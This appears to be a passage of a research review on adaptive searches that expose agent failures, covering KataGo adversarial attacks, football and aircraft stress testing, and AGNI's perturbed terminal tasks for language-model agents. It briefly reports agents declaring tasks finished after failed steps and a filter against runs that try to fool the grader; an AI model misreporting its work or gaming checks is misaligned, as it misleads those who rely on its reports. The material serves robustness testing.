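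| ACCEL | One tenth, then edited | Yes | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| Terrain curriculum | Rises and falls with success | Yes | 62.3% | 45.8% |

On random levels, training on easy levels improved scores more than choosing levels adaptively. Easy randomisation scored 26.7 points higher than ordinary domain randomisation, compared with 11.0 points higher for Robust PLR, which selects among full-difficulty levels. ACCEL, which starts with the same easy levels as easy randomisation and adds selection and editing, scored 7.9 points lower than easy randomisation.

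These test levels are fairly easy, so training on easy levels resembles the test more closely. This probably explains some of the gap, but ordinary domain randomisation was not in the top group for any robot at full difficulty either, even though it trains on exactly those levels. The test also leaves the best methods little room to differ, because the robots have to follow steering commands and even perfect steering would take Go1 far enough on only about 70% of levels.

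Adaptive choice helped more on held-out terrain. Easy randomisation matched the terrain curriculum on random levels, but on held-out terrain it scored 7.2 points below the curriculum and 6.5 below ACCEL. Mixed randomisation came closer, beating ordinary domain randomisation by 12.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the terrain curriculum, the best method. For Go1, a wide range of difficulties without adaptation therefore accounts for about four fifths of the best method's improvement.

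The same calculation gives about nine tenths for W01-TEK, roughly half for Go2 and Barkour, and only a seventh for Spot. These shares are, if anything, too low, because they compare mixed randomisation with whichever of eleven adaptive methods did best on each robot, which again selects on noisy results.

Learnability also had mixed results. When it replaced positive value loss in PLR's memory, success on Barkour's held-out terrain rose from 37.0% to 45.2%, the best result for that robot. In a version of ACCEL on W01-TEK, the same change lowered success on random levels from 91.2% to 83.8%. PLR with learnability only approximates SFL, because it keeps a running memory instead of rebuilding its selection from thousands of new levels.

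The slopes, steps, gaps and blocks in the held-out terrain all appear in training too, although the held-out trenches are up to 20 cm wide and the training generator stopped at 6 cm. Good results there show that an agent can handle larger or more regular versions of familiar obstacles, but not how it would cope with a new kind of obstacle.

Gilewicz and colleagues limit their conclusions to one learning algorithm and one training budget per robot. Agents for Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training stopped, so the rankings could change with longer training. The researchers set the range of terrains to suit W01-TEK, and no method solved more than 5.0% of full-difficulty levels with Go2, Barkour or Spot. They also did not correct for the large number of comparisons they made.

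Another weakness of the top-group counts is that erratic methods qualify more easily. On W01-TEK's random levels, one method made the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points between runs, while easy randomisation missed it with an average of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

### A weak teacher may still find failures

Both studies measured agents after training. Since the best levels for training need not be the best for testing, a search whose levels train agents badly may still be good at finding failures. Training results also depend on how easy the first levels are, how fast the agent learns and when training stops, none of which matters when testing a frozen agent.

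A method that works well for choosing training levels can work poorly for testing. Learnability is zero on a level that the agent always fails, so SFL would discard a frozen agent's most consistent failures. A stress test could use the failure rate instead, as Rutherford and colleagues did in their check on true regret, if there is a way to exclude impossible levels.

Gilewicz and colleagues count a level as solvable if any of the 70 agents trained for that robot succeeds on it at least once in four attempts. Because these agents have different training histories, they should be less likely than PAIRED's two agents to all fail on the same solvable level. All 70 will still fail on some solvable levels.

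The closest thing to direct evidence on finding failures is the record of which levels PLR and ACCEL kept. At least half of those levels had success rates of about 95% or more, so a tester who treated the saved levels as a list of weaknesses would mostly have seen successes. This is evidence against the scores those methods used to select levels, but it is little evidence about whether editing or replaying levels would uncover failures under a better score.

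Neither study compared the searches directly. That would mean running each search against the same frozen agents for the same number of episodes, then counting the distinct, solvable failures that recur in fresh episodes.

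## Has adaptive search exposed weaknesses that standard tests had missed?

Researchers have run adaptive searches against finished, frozen agents in Go, simulated football, aircraft collision avoidance and driving. A failure found this way is strong evidence for the method if the agent had passed the usual tests, other people can reproduce the failure, and random testing with the same budget would have missed it. None of the four cases has good evidence for all three conditions. Go has by far the best evidence of reproduction, and aircraft collision avoidance has the clearest comparison with random testing.

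### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as one visit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They estimate that at 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than the best human players, so it had passed the usual tests of a Go program.

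Researchers froze the Go program KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. This attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished KataGo and learn little, so it started against early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

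The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones could stop its largest territory from counting. After training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

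A new attacker trained against the patched program found a quite different strategy. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo. At 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

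The attacker loses to amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being a stronger Go player. Its losses also show that the positions KataGo lost were not especially hard.

People have reproduced the failure many times. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. KataGo's creator, David Wu, confirmed both weaknesses, and other players have used the ring strategy to beat KataGo and four other strong programs. The Go player who wrote the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* at first wrongly assumed that the attacker must be a very strong player and that no human could copy it.

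An opponent moving at random would almost certainly never set the ring trap, which takes a long series of coordinated moves, but the main experiments include no random search with the attacker's budget to confirm this. The nearest substitute is KataGo's own training, which used about seven times as much computing as the ring attacker and left the fault in place. That training was self-play, however, so KataGo faced only opponents that chose moves the way it did. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple hand-written strategies. None did well against the patched KataGo, but one, playing white, won almost half its games against the unpatched version, so a person with a simple idea could have found at least one weakness.

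Go also differs from the mazes and terrain of earlier sections because the search changed only the opponent, while the board and rules stayed the same. The opponent is part of KataGo's environment because it determines how the board changes between KataGo's turns. An opponent can also respond to every move, whereas a maze stays fixed once it is built, so an opponent has many more chances to steer an agent into trouble. The Go case is therefore evidence by analogy for searches over other parts of an environment.

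### New attacks on the defended programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' results page, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

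Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might cause trouble with large groups of stones. The researchers therefore trained a new program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

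The table shows how newly trained attackers did against all these programs. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move (defender) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
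| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring (last attacker of the arms race) | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring (separately trained attacker) | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring (separately trained attacker) | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

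Every defence in the table failed against at least one new attacker, though more search by the defender usually helped. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, but it was nearly harmless at 4,096 visits. The last attacker of the arms race used 26% as much and still worked at 65,536 visits. So the defences increased the computing needed for a successful attack but didn't rule one out. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results can't show how later versions would do.

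Most of the new attacks used rings again, varying the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. To a human player these differences are subtle and make the defence no harder. After thousands of training games with rings, KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular rings it had met rather than rings in general.

If someone had saved the original attacker's games as a fixed test suite, the May 2023 network would have scored almost perfectly on it while still having the underlying weakness. Only a new search against that network could reveal that the weakness remained.

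The gift attack is the exception among the later discoveries. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This saves a group of the attacker's stones that would otherwise have been captured. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. This report grades the attack as an unforeseen combination, which is one of the two milder grades. The ring also belongs to one of those two grades, because every position in these games was legal.

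### Keeping an archive of different failures

Training an attacker only to win gives it no incentive to find a second weakness once it has found one. Wang and colleagues discovered the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick by hand. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack, but another attacker trained from the same starting point learned the ring attack anyway.

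*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a search method with variety built in, and uses it to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that controls a team's ten outfield players in a football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. A level is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play runs from there for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match.

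MADRID stores its levels in a grid. It divides the pitch into 160 squares according to the ball's position, and each square has a cell for each of 51 reference policies, which makes 8,160 cells. The reference policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the simulator. The search picks a stored level, shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts, and estimates TiZero's regret in the new position. It stores the new level in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a level with lower regret. A new level can therefore replace only one that has the same reference policy and the ball in the same square.

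The regret estimate compares two short games from the same position, both against TiZero:

estimated regret = result of the reference policy − result of TiZero itself,

where a result is 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores. In a hopeless position both concede and the estimate is zero, as in a maze with a walled-in goal. The football simulator is partly random, so the researchers average over four repetitions. The highest value they mention is 1.75. Since the maximum is 2, this means that seven of the eight games ended with a goal against the tested side's interest: the reference policy scored, or TiZero conceded from the position it was meant to handle.

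Suppose a search finds one position in which TiZero scores an own goal, with an estimated regret of 1.5, and another in which it wastes an attack, with an estimated regret of 1. A search for the single worst case will keep altering the own-goal position and may produce many versions of the same mistake. A search that uses a grid also keeps the wasted attack, because the ball is at the other end of the pitch and the position therefore belongs in a different cell. It can then edit that position further, which may lead to worse failures in neighbouring cells.

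The researchers watched the levels with the highest regret and sorted the errors by hand. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. It sometimes shot into its own goal when under no pressure. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders could fail to stop one opponent who walked past them with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles when it could have moved towards the middle first, and kept the ball when a teammate was better placed. In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a policy that is weaker overall did better than TiZero.

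A random search that also kept an archive did nearly as well at first but then fell behind, because it drew each new position from scratch instead of building on earlier finds. This is the fairest comparison in the study, and it suggests that random testing would have exposed some of the same errors. The other baseline is less informative because it averages regret over random positions, which reveals little about the worst ones. That average was slightly below zero because TiZero is usually the better player.

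The regret values are probably too high, because each cell keeps the highest of many noisy four-game averages. The errors are recorded on video and easy to recognise, but the evidence comes from the team's own experiments and lacks the outside replication that makes the Go results convincing.

An archive also separates levels only along the axes that its designers choose. Offside passes can fill dozens of cells because the ball can be in dozens of places. If two unrelated weaknesses occur in the same square, the archive keeps only the one with the higher regret. Designers could add running speed as an axis to look for trouble with slow opponents, but only if they already suspected it.

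### Are the failures contrived?

MADRID starts from positions with players scattered at random, and some of the positions it finds may never arise in a match. A developer could reasonably argue that failures in those positions don't need fixing. Measuring regret only partly addresses this objection, because a failure is avoidable if a weaker policy handles the position, but the position may still never arise.

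The objection is stronger in driving, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use this example to argue that a search should look for the most likely failure, not just any failure. They applied the idea to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

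The search starts from a fixed arrangement of aircraft and chooses what happens by chance at each time step, mainly how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction from the system. A statistical model learned from radar data gives the probability density of each choice. The search works by setting the seed of the simulator's random number generator, so it can replay any flight exactly without access to the inside of the software. Its reward has three parts:

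- at each step before the end, log *p*(*x* | *s*), where *p* is the density of disturbance *x* in state *s*;
- at the end, a fixed bonus if a near-collision has occurred;
- otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

The penalty guides the search towards near-collisions before it has found any. After that, the log densities determine which near-collision has the highest reward. A sum of logs is the log of a product, so this is also the near-collision with the highest density over the whole flight. If two flights both end in a near-collision and differ only in one manoeuvre, which has a density of 0.5 in the first flight and 0.001 in the second, the first flight's reward is higher by ln 500, or about 6.2.

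The adaptive search ran 2,000 simulated flights from each of 100 starting arrangements of two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison on a laptop, random sampling found no near-collisions from 100 arrangements when given the same computing time as the search, which found more as its time increased.

The search clearly did better there, but standard tests also find near-collisions. In nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, about 20% lower than the older system, TCAS. If all encounters counted equally, the prototype had about 1,000 near-collisions in those tests. Random testing on that scale shows how often near-collisions happen. The search is better at quickly finding one from a given starting arrangement and at identifying the most likely way for it to happen.

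Most of the failures the search found in two-aircraft encounters combine several pieces of bad luck. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to react, so the one told to climb was by then the lower of the two and climbed towards the other. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 arrangements, and some of them revealed a fault in the logic. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends, but in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, followed the same vertical instruction, and gained no separation. The developers already knew of this important fault when Lee and colleagues reported it, but the search had found it independently.

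Lee and colleagues also used the older system, TCAS, as a reference agent and searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best flights from each of 2,700 starting arrangements, and 28 of these 27,000 flights ended in a near-collision for ACAS X alone. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 near-collisions for TCAS alone. Testers can use such a search to check whether a new version has introduced faults, even when it is safer overall.

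The researchers gave their findings to the ACAS X team during the system's development, and in September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) described the method in a general form, with aircraft encounters as one application.

A likelihood term makes the failures less contrived only to the extent that the probability model is accurate. In some of the near-collisions, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implies, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings that real pilots receive. Making the system intervene sooner in such cases would also cause more unnecessary alarms in ordinary traffic. Whether a failure is worth fixing depends on how often it occurs, which can't be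 determined from the probability density of a single flight. One of the examples has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but every long flight has a tiny density, including the uneventful ones. A tester can use densities to rank flights within one model, but needs an estimate over all flights to get a failure rate, for instance by importance sampling.

### Traffic that learns to cause trouble

As in Uesato and colleagues' carmaker example, dangerous moments are too rare for ordinary test driving to find reliably. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the other vehicles in a simulation to create such moments for the car under test. This training is difficult because almost all driving data is uneventful. If one second in 10,000 is dangerous, a network that learns from every second trains almost entirely on moments when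 its choice hardly mattered.

Their solution was to cut the uneventful stretches from the training data and keep the moments that demand a reaction. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for vehicle testing, gives the example of another driver running a red light. The trained traffic then behaves normally most of the time and makes hostile moves at critical moments. Feng and colleagues report that this makes safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also ran a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while feeding its software simulated vehicles as if they were on the road around it.

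These factors measure how much testing an evaluation requires. They are good evidence that the same amount of random testing would produce far fewer dangerous events, but they are not evidence that a car had a weakness earlier tests had missed. Xu and colleagues' 2026 search for parking failures has a similar limit, because it varied only what the researchers had chosen to vary.

### Rare until someone looks for it

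It makes sense to include likelihood in the score when nothing in the environment is trying to make the agent fail. Wind doesn't depend on a pilot's weaknesses, and two pilots about to cross paths are both trying to avoid a collision. A near-collision that requires five unlikely events in a row will therefore remain rare even after someone publishes the sequence.

In Go, a search with a likelihood term, which favors likely failures, would have missed the most important finding. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the ring strategy against it before their attacker did. A model of ordinary opponents fitted to games from those years would have given the strategy a probability close to zero. The failure was rare only because nobody had looked for it, and once the attacker's games were public, people could learn the strategy and beat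 top programs with it.

Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness without estimating how often attacks occur. They ask whether a human would make the same losing blunder, and how much computing it takes to train an attacker that wins reliably. By the second measure the arms race helped, because KataGo became much harder to beat when it searched deeply. At 256 visits, however, a new attacker won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, about a thirtieth of the computing used to train KataGo originally.

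Road traffic falls between these cases. Most drivers want to avoid a crash, so a tester can estimate from traffic data how often they cut in or brake hard. But people adapt to the cars around them. If pedestrians learn that an automated car always stops for someone at the kerb, more of them will step out in front of it, and the old data will underestimate how often this happens.

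## What does the method show about language-model agents?

Researchers used adversaries to build practice websites before web agents ran on large language models. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), Gur, Jaques and colleagues trained neural networks to fill in forms and book flights. Their adversary built each website from 40 ready-made parts, such as navigation bars, text boxes and shopping carts, choosing the number of pages and the parts on each. Two navigators then tried the site, and the adversary's reward was the better navigator's return minus the average of the two. Dennis and colleagues had found this measure of regret less useful in mazes than a permanent reference agent. Gur and colleagues combined it with a budget, so that adding parts lowered the adversary's reward when the navigators failed and raised it when they succeeded. During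 training, the sites came to have fewer pages with more on each. The trained navigators did better on unfamiliar sites than those trained with earlier methods, and they completed some tasks more than 80% of the time.

A language-model agent's environment is often a whole computer, with thousands of files, programs, permissions and settings. Changing one of these at random usually either makes no difference to the task or makes it impossible, so a search needs some way to identify which parts the agent depends on.

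### How AGNI chooses what to change

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) get this information from successful runs in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They study terminal agents, which are language models that do tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the output. Each task has an instruction, an environment and a grader. The environment is usually a container, a self-contained system with its own files and programs, and the grader is a set of fixed scripts that check the result. An agent that completes a task normally relies on some assumptions that the instruction doesn't guarantee. The researchers' pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), finds one of these assumptions and makes it false.

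Their example is an agent that saves its output in a directory called /workspace and takes for granted that it may write there. Such a task would go through the pipeline like this:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. If it never succeeds, the pipeline drops the task. Here, some attempts succeed by writing a file to /workspace.
2. An analyser program compares these attempts with a reference solution and lists the assumptions behind them. One is that /workspace is writable. The analyser also notes what an agent would have to notice if the assumption were false.
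3. A generator proposes changes that would break an assumption, such as making /workspace read-only. It considers what the agent can observe, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do and how the system responds, and suggests five changes for each of these that applies.
4. The generator edits the container and writes a new reference solution, which first restores write access and then saves the file. The instruction and the standard for success stay the same.
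5. The grader checks both reference solutions in the altered environment. The new one must pass and the old one must fail. If the old solution had saved its file somewhere else, it would still pass, and the pipeline would drop the change.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times, with no hint of the change, and must succeed at least once.
7. The analyser reads these attempts. Every success must show the agent dealing with the change, and no attempt may show it trying to fool the grader.

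The analyser and the generator are also GPT-5.5, with different instructions. One original task can yield up to eight altered ones.

Many of the resulting obstacles are less obvious than a read-only directory. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, which GPT-5.5 did with the standard command nohup. The altered container has a script of the same name that does not start the server, although starting it without nohup still works. In another task, the agent has to count the log-file lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered files store the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing and reports no error. In one run, GPT-5.5 repeated the search, accepted the counts of zero and failed. In another, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and counted correctly.

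### Seven models on 345 pairs of tasks

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, with five attempts per model and task. The pairs came from three sources: Endless Terminals (140), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87). The researchers measure robustness by the adaptation gap:

adaptation gap = success rate on original tasks − success rate on altered tasks.

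The table gives both success rates for each model, in per cent.

| Model | Endless Terminals (original → altered) | TB-Lite (original → altered) | Terminal-Bench 2 (original → altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
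| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks from every source, and the ranking of the models changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was 1.8 points ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks and 12.8 points behind it on the altered ones. With 140 pairs, the small lead could easily be chance, but the large deficit probably isn't. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also changed places. Two models that look equally good on a standard test can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle a changed environment.

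The drop in points can mislead, because a model that solves few of the original tasks has few points to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 points, about two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost 9.1 points, a tenth of its successes.

The averages also depend on which pairs the researchers chose. They sorted the candidates by difficulty and plausibility and sampled from each group, so the averages do not measure how often a change in ordinary use would make an agent fail. Singh and colleagues say that the failure rates apply only to these tests.

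### Where the agents get stuck

An agent may fail because it never finds out what has changed, or because it can't handle the change once it does. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues repeated the Endless Terminals test with instructions that stated the change but gave no advice on how to handle it. This recovered 71.7% of the gap on average (59.2% to 82.1% for individual models). Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover and explain the change during the task. The rest suggests that some changes are hard to handle even for an agent that knows about them.

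The agents usually noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 read every altered run on Endless Terminals and marked how far the agent got. By this grading, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a problem equally often, in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a way past it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

Weaker models often repeated what had just failed. Grok-4.20 retried a failed method, or a trivial variation of it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Some also gave up early. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished right after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of runs. In one run of the server task, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it, but in another it kept using nohup and failed.

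These marks are less independent of success than they appear. A run counts as having found a way past the change only if the new method worked, so the definition itself partly links the marks to success. The model that assigned the marks also had access to each run's outcome, and may have been more likely to credit successful runs with a correct diagnosis. Its instructions prohibited inferring a diagnosis from the final result, but it may still have done so.

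More reasoning effort helped in some cases. Raising it from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and shrank its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13.1 points on altered tasks, but its gap hardly shrank. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

### A search that takes one step

AGNI is adaptive in a limited sense. It bases each change on what GPT-5.5 did earlier, whichever model is later tested. It also doesn't use failures to look for worse ones. It stops after breaking one assumption, whereas ACCEL keeps editing the best environments it finds. When AGNI's pipeline rejects a proposed change, it records why and avoids similar proposals for that task, but the reasons concern whether the altered task is sound.

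The solver, GPT-5.5, acts as a reference agent, and the pipeline discards any altered task it cannot solve, so the method cannot test other agents on those tasks. This filter isn't needed to show that a solution exists, because the new reference solution has already passed the grader. But the program that wrote that solution had information about the change, while the solver's success shows that an agent can work out the change from inside the task.

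The cost is that the hardest tasks tend to disappear. If GPT-5.5 would solve an altered task once in 20 attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in eight is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%,

so the pipeline drops about two in three such tasks. The test therefore says little about obstacles that would defeat the strongest models. It also makes GPT-5.5's own scores hard to compare with the others. The filter favours GPT-5.5, since it has solved every altered task at least once, but the changes target its habits in particular.

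To test whether changes aimed at GPT-5.5 matter to other models, Singh and colleagues checked whether each run used a tool, file or path that the change affected. Across the seven models and three sources, between 90.7% and 99.0% of altered runs did, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided the changed part altogether. This rules out the possibility that other models simply went around the obstacles. It is weaker evidence that they shared GPT-5.5's assumptions, because an agent can use a file without being hindered by a change to it. For example, any agent that counts lines in the logs has to open them, whatever it assumes about their encoding. The models had also used these parts in 91.0% to 99.1% of their runs on the original tasks. The fall in success is better evidence that the changes hindered them.

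The check cannot reveal assumptions that the search missed. If Kimi-2.6 relies on a tool that GPT-5.5 never uses, GPT-5.5's runs won't reveal that assumption, so AGNI won't break it. A tester who cares about one particular model could start from that model's own successful runs.

The usual alternative is for researchers to write a list of disturbances in advance. *DeepStress* (2026) tests search agents this way by varying how trustworthy, relevant and accurate the retrieved evidence is. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests five models in a grid game with misread tiles, spreading hazards, failed moves and sudden rule changes. With such a list, researchers can easily switch on one disturbance at a time and measure its effect, which is much harder with AGNI's one-off changes, but they can test only the disturbances they thought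 of.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report that the best model changed with grid size. Gemini 3 Pro led on the smallest grid with 50% and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one with 42%, but each time another model was only two points behind. Each model played 50 games per grid size, so differences of ten points can easily arise by chance. The changes in ranking in AGNI's results are better supported.

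### Training on altered tasks

Ordinary training improved an agent's skill at the original tasks much more than its ability to adapt. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 original tasks, then replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones. Most runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. ECHO, the other method, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The table shows results on unseen pairs from Endless Terminals.

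| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, half altered, from different originals | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| GRPO, both versions, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

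Training on altered tasks more than doubled GRPO's success on altered tests without lowering its success on original ones. ECHO did almost as well on altered tests without training on any altered tasks. A better training method can therefore achieve some of what better environments do, although ECHO left a much larger gap between success on original and altered tests.

For the last row, the researchers had the model label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. They then tried rewarding particular labels and actions. A bonus for trying new fixes after a diagnosed failure raised the share of commands that failed from 17.0% to 41.2%, although the reward also included a penalty for failed commands. Success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

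AGNI generated all the altered tests and the altered training tasks, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the kind of change that GPT-5.5 tends to generate. TB-Lite is a partial check because its original tasks come from elsewhere. Training on both versions produced only a small gain there, raising success on altered tasks from 2.7% to 5.0%. A test on naturally occurring changes, such as those from software updates, would be more convincing.

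More variety in training isn't always better, either. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work from images on up to 200 types of environment with a fixed computing budget. Performance sometimes fell as they added types.

### Closing the loop

Several recent systems, like ACCEL, keep adjusting the environment to the agent's latest results, but most do so for training. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards a simulator for producing tasks on which the agent's success rate is close to a chosen target. In *Role-Agent* (2026), a language model reads the agent's failed runs, identifies the type of mistake and has the agent practice further on tasks that have led to similar mistakes. In related systems, such as Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues' *COvolve* (2026) and *SimWorld Studio* (2026), language models write training environments as code.

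*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the help an agent gets rather than the obstacles it meets. In the paper's example, an agent guesses two airport codes, receives the message that no route exists, and gives up. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the attempt zero and has the agent try again under the same conditions. SEAL uses fixed rules to label what went wrong at each turn. In the next round of training, it adds hints suited to the most common mistakes, such as a reminder of what a tool requires. It also gives more weight to runs whose mistakes have a clear remedy. The tasks, the tools and the program that checks the answers stay the same throughout, and the hints are removed when training ends.

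A model trained with SEAL succeeded on 40.25% of 400 unseen tool-use tasks, compared with 30.75% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training tasks. Hu and colleagues report only one training run per condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. The comparison also measures how well the agent learned, not how robust it is. SEAL makes practice easier where the agent struggles, while a stress test would have to make the tasks harder there.

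Other researchers have used closed loops to test existing models. *CART* (2026) starts from fixed test prompts, adapts them to each model's responses, and reports weaknesses that replaying the original prompts tends to miss. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) similarly tests the security of search agents, using attacks that evolve from round to round.

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in more detail. The loop tests customer-service agents by varying what the user asks for. The user is part of such an agent's environment, much as the opponent was part of KataGo's. For instance, one airline's policy requires all flights in a booking to be in the same cabin class. In a test, a customer with two business-class flights might ask to move only one to economy, which the agent should refuse.

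The program talks to the agent and collects policy statements from its replies. It then combines each statement with one of 91 instructions for changing a request, such as leaving out a required detail or approving only part of a proposal. In one experiment, this gave 11,466 combinations, and a run could try at most 400 of them. The program gives priority to statements unlike those it has already used. It selects the instruction with a bandit algorithm, which divides attempts between instructions that have worked well and those it has hardly tried.

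The bandit receives a reward of 1 when the agent passes a test, 0.5 when the result is unclear and 0 when the agent fails. Lin and colleagues chose these rewards because the program cannot distinguish failures caused by the agent from those caused by a badly written test or a mistaken judge. They assume that the agent follows its policy most of the time, so a test that it passes is more likely to be sound. They acknowledge that the rewards steer the search away from instructions that expose real faults.

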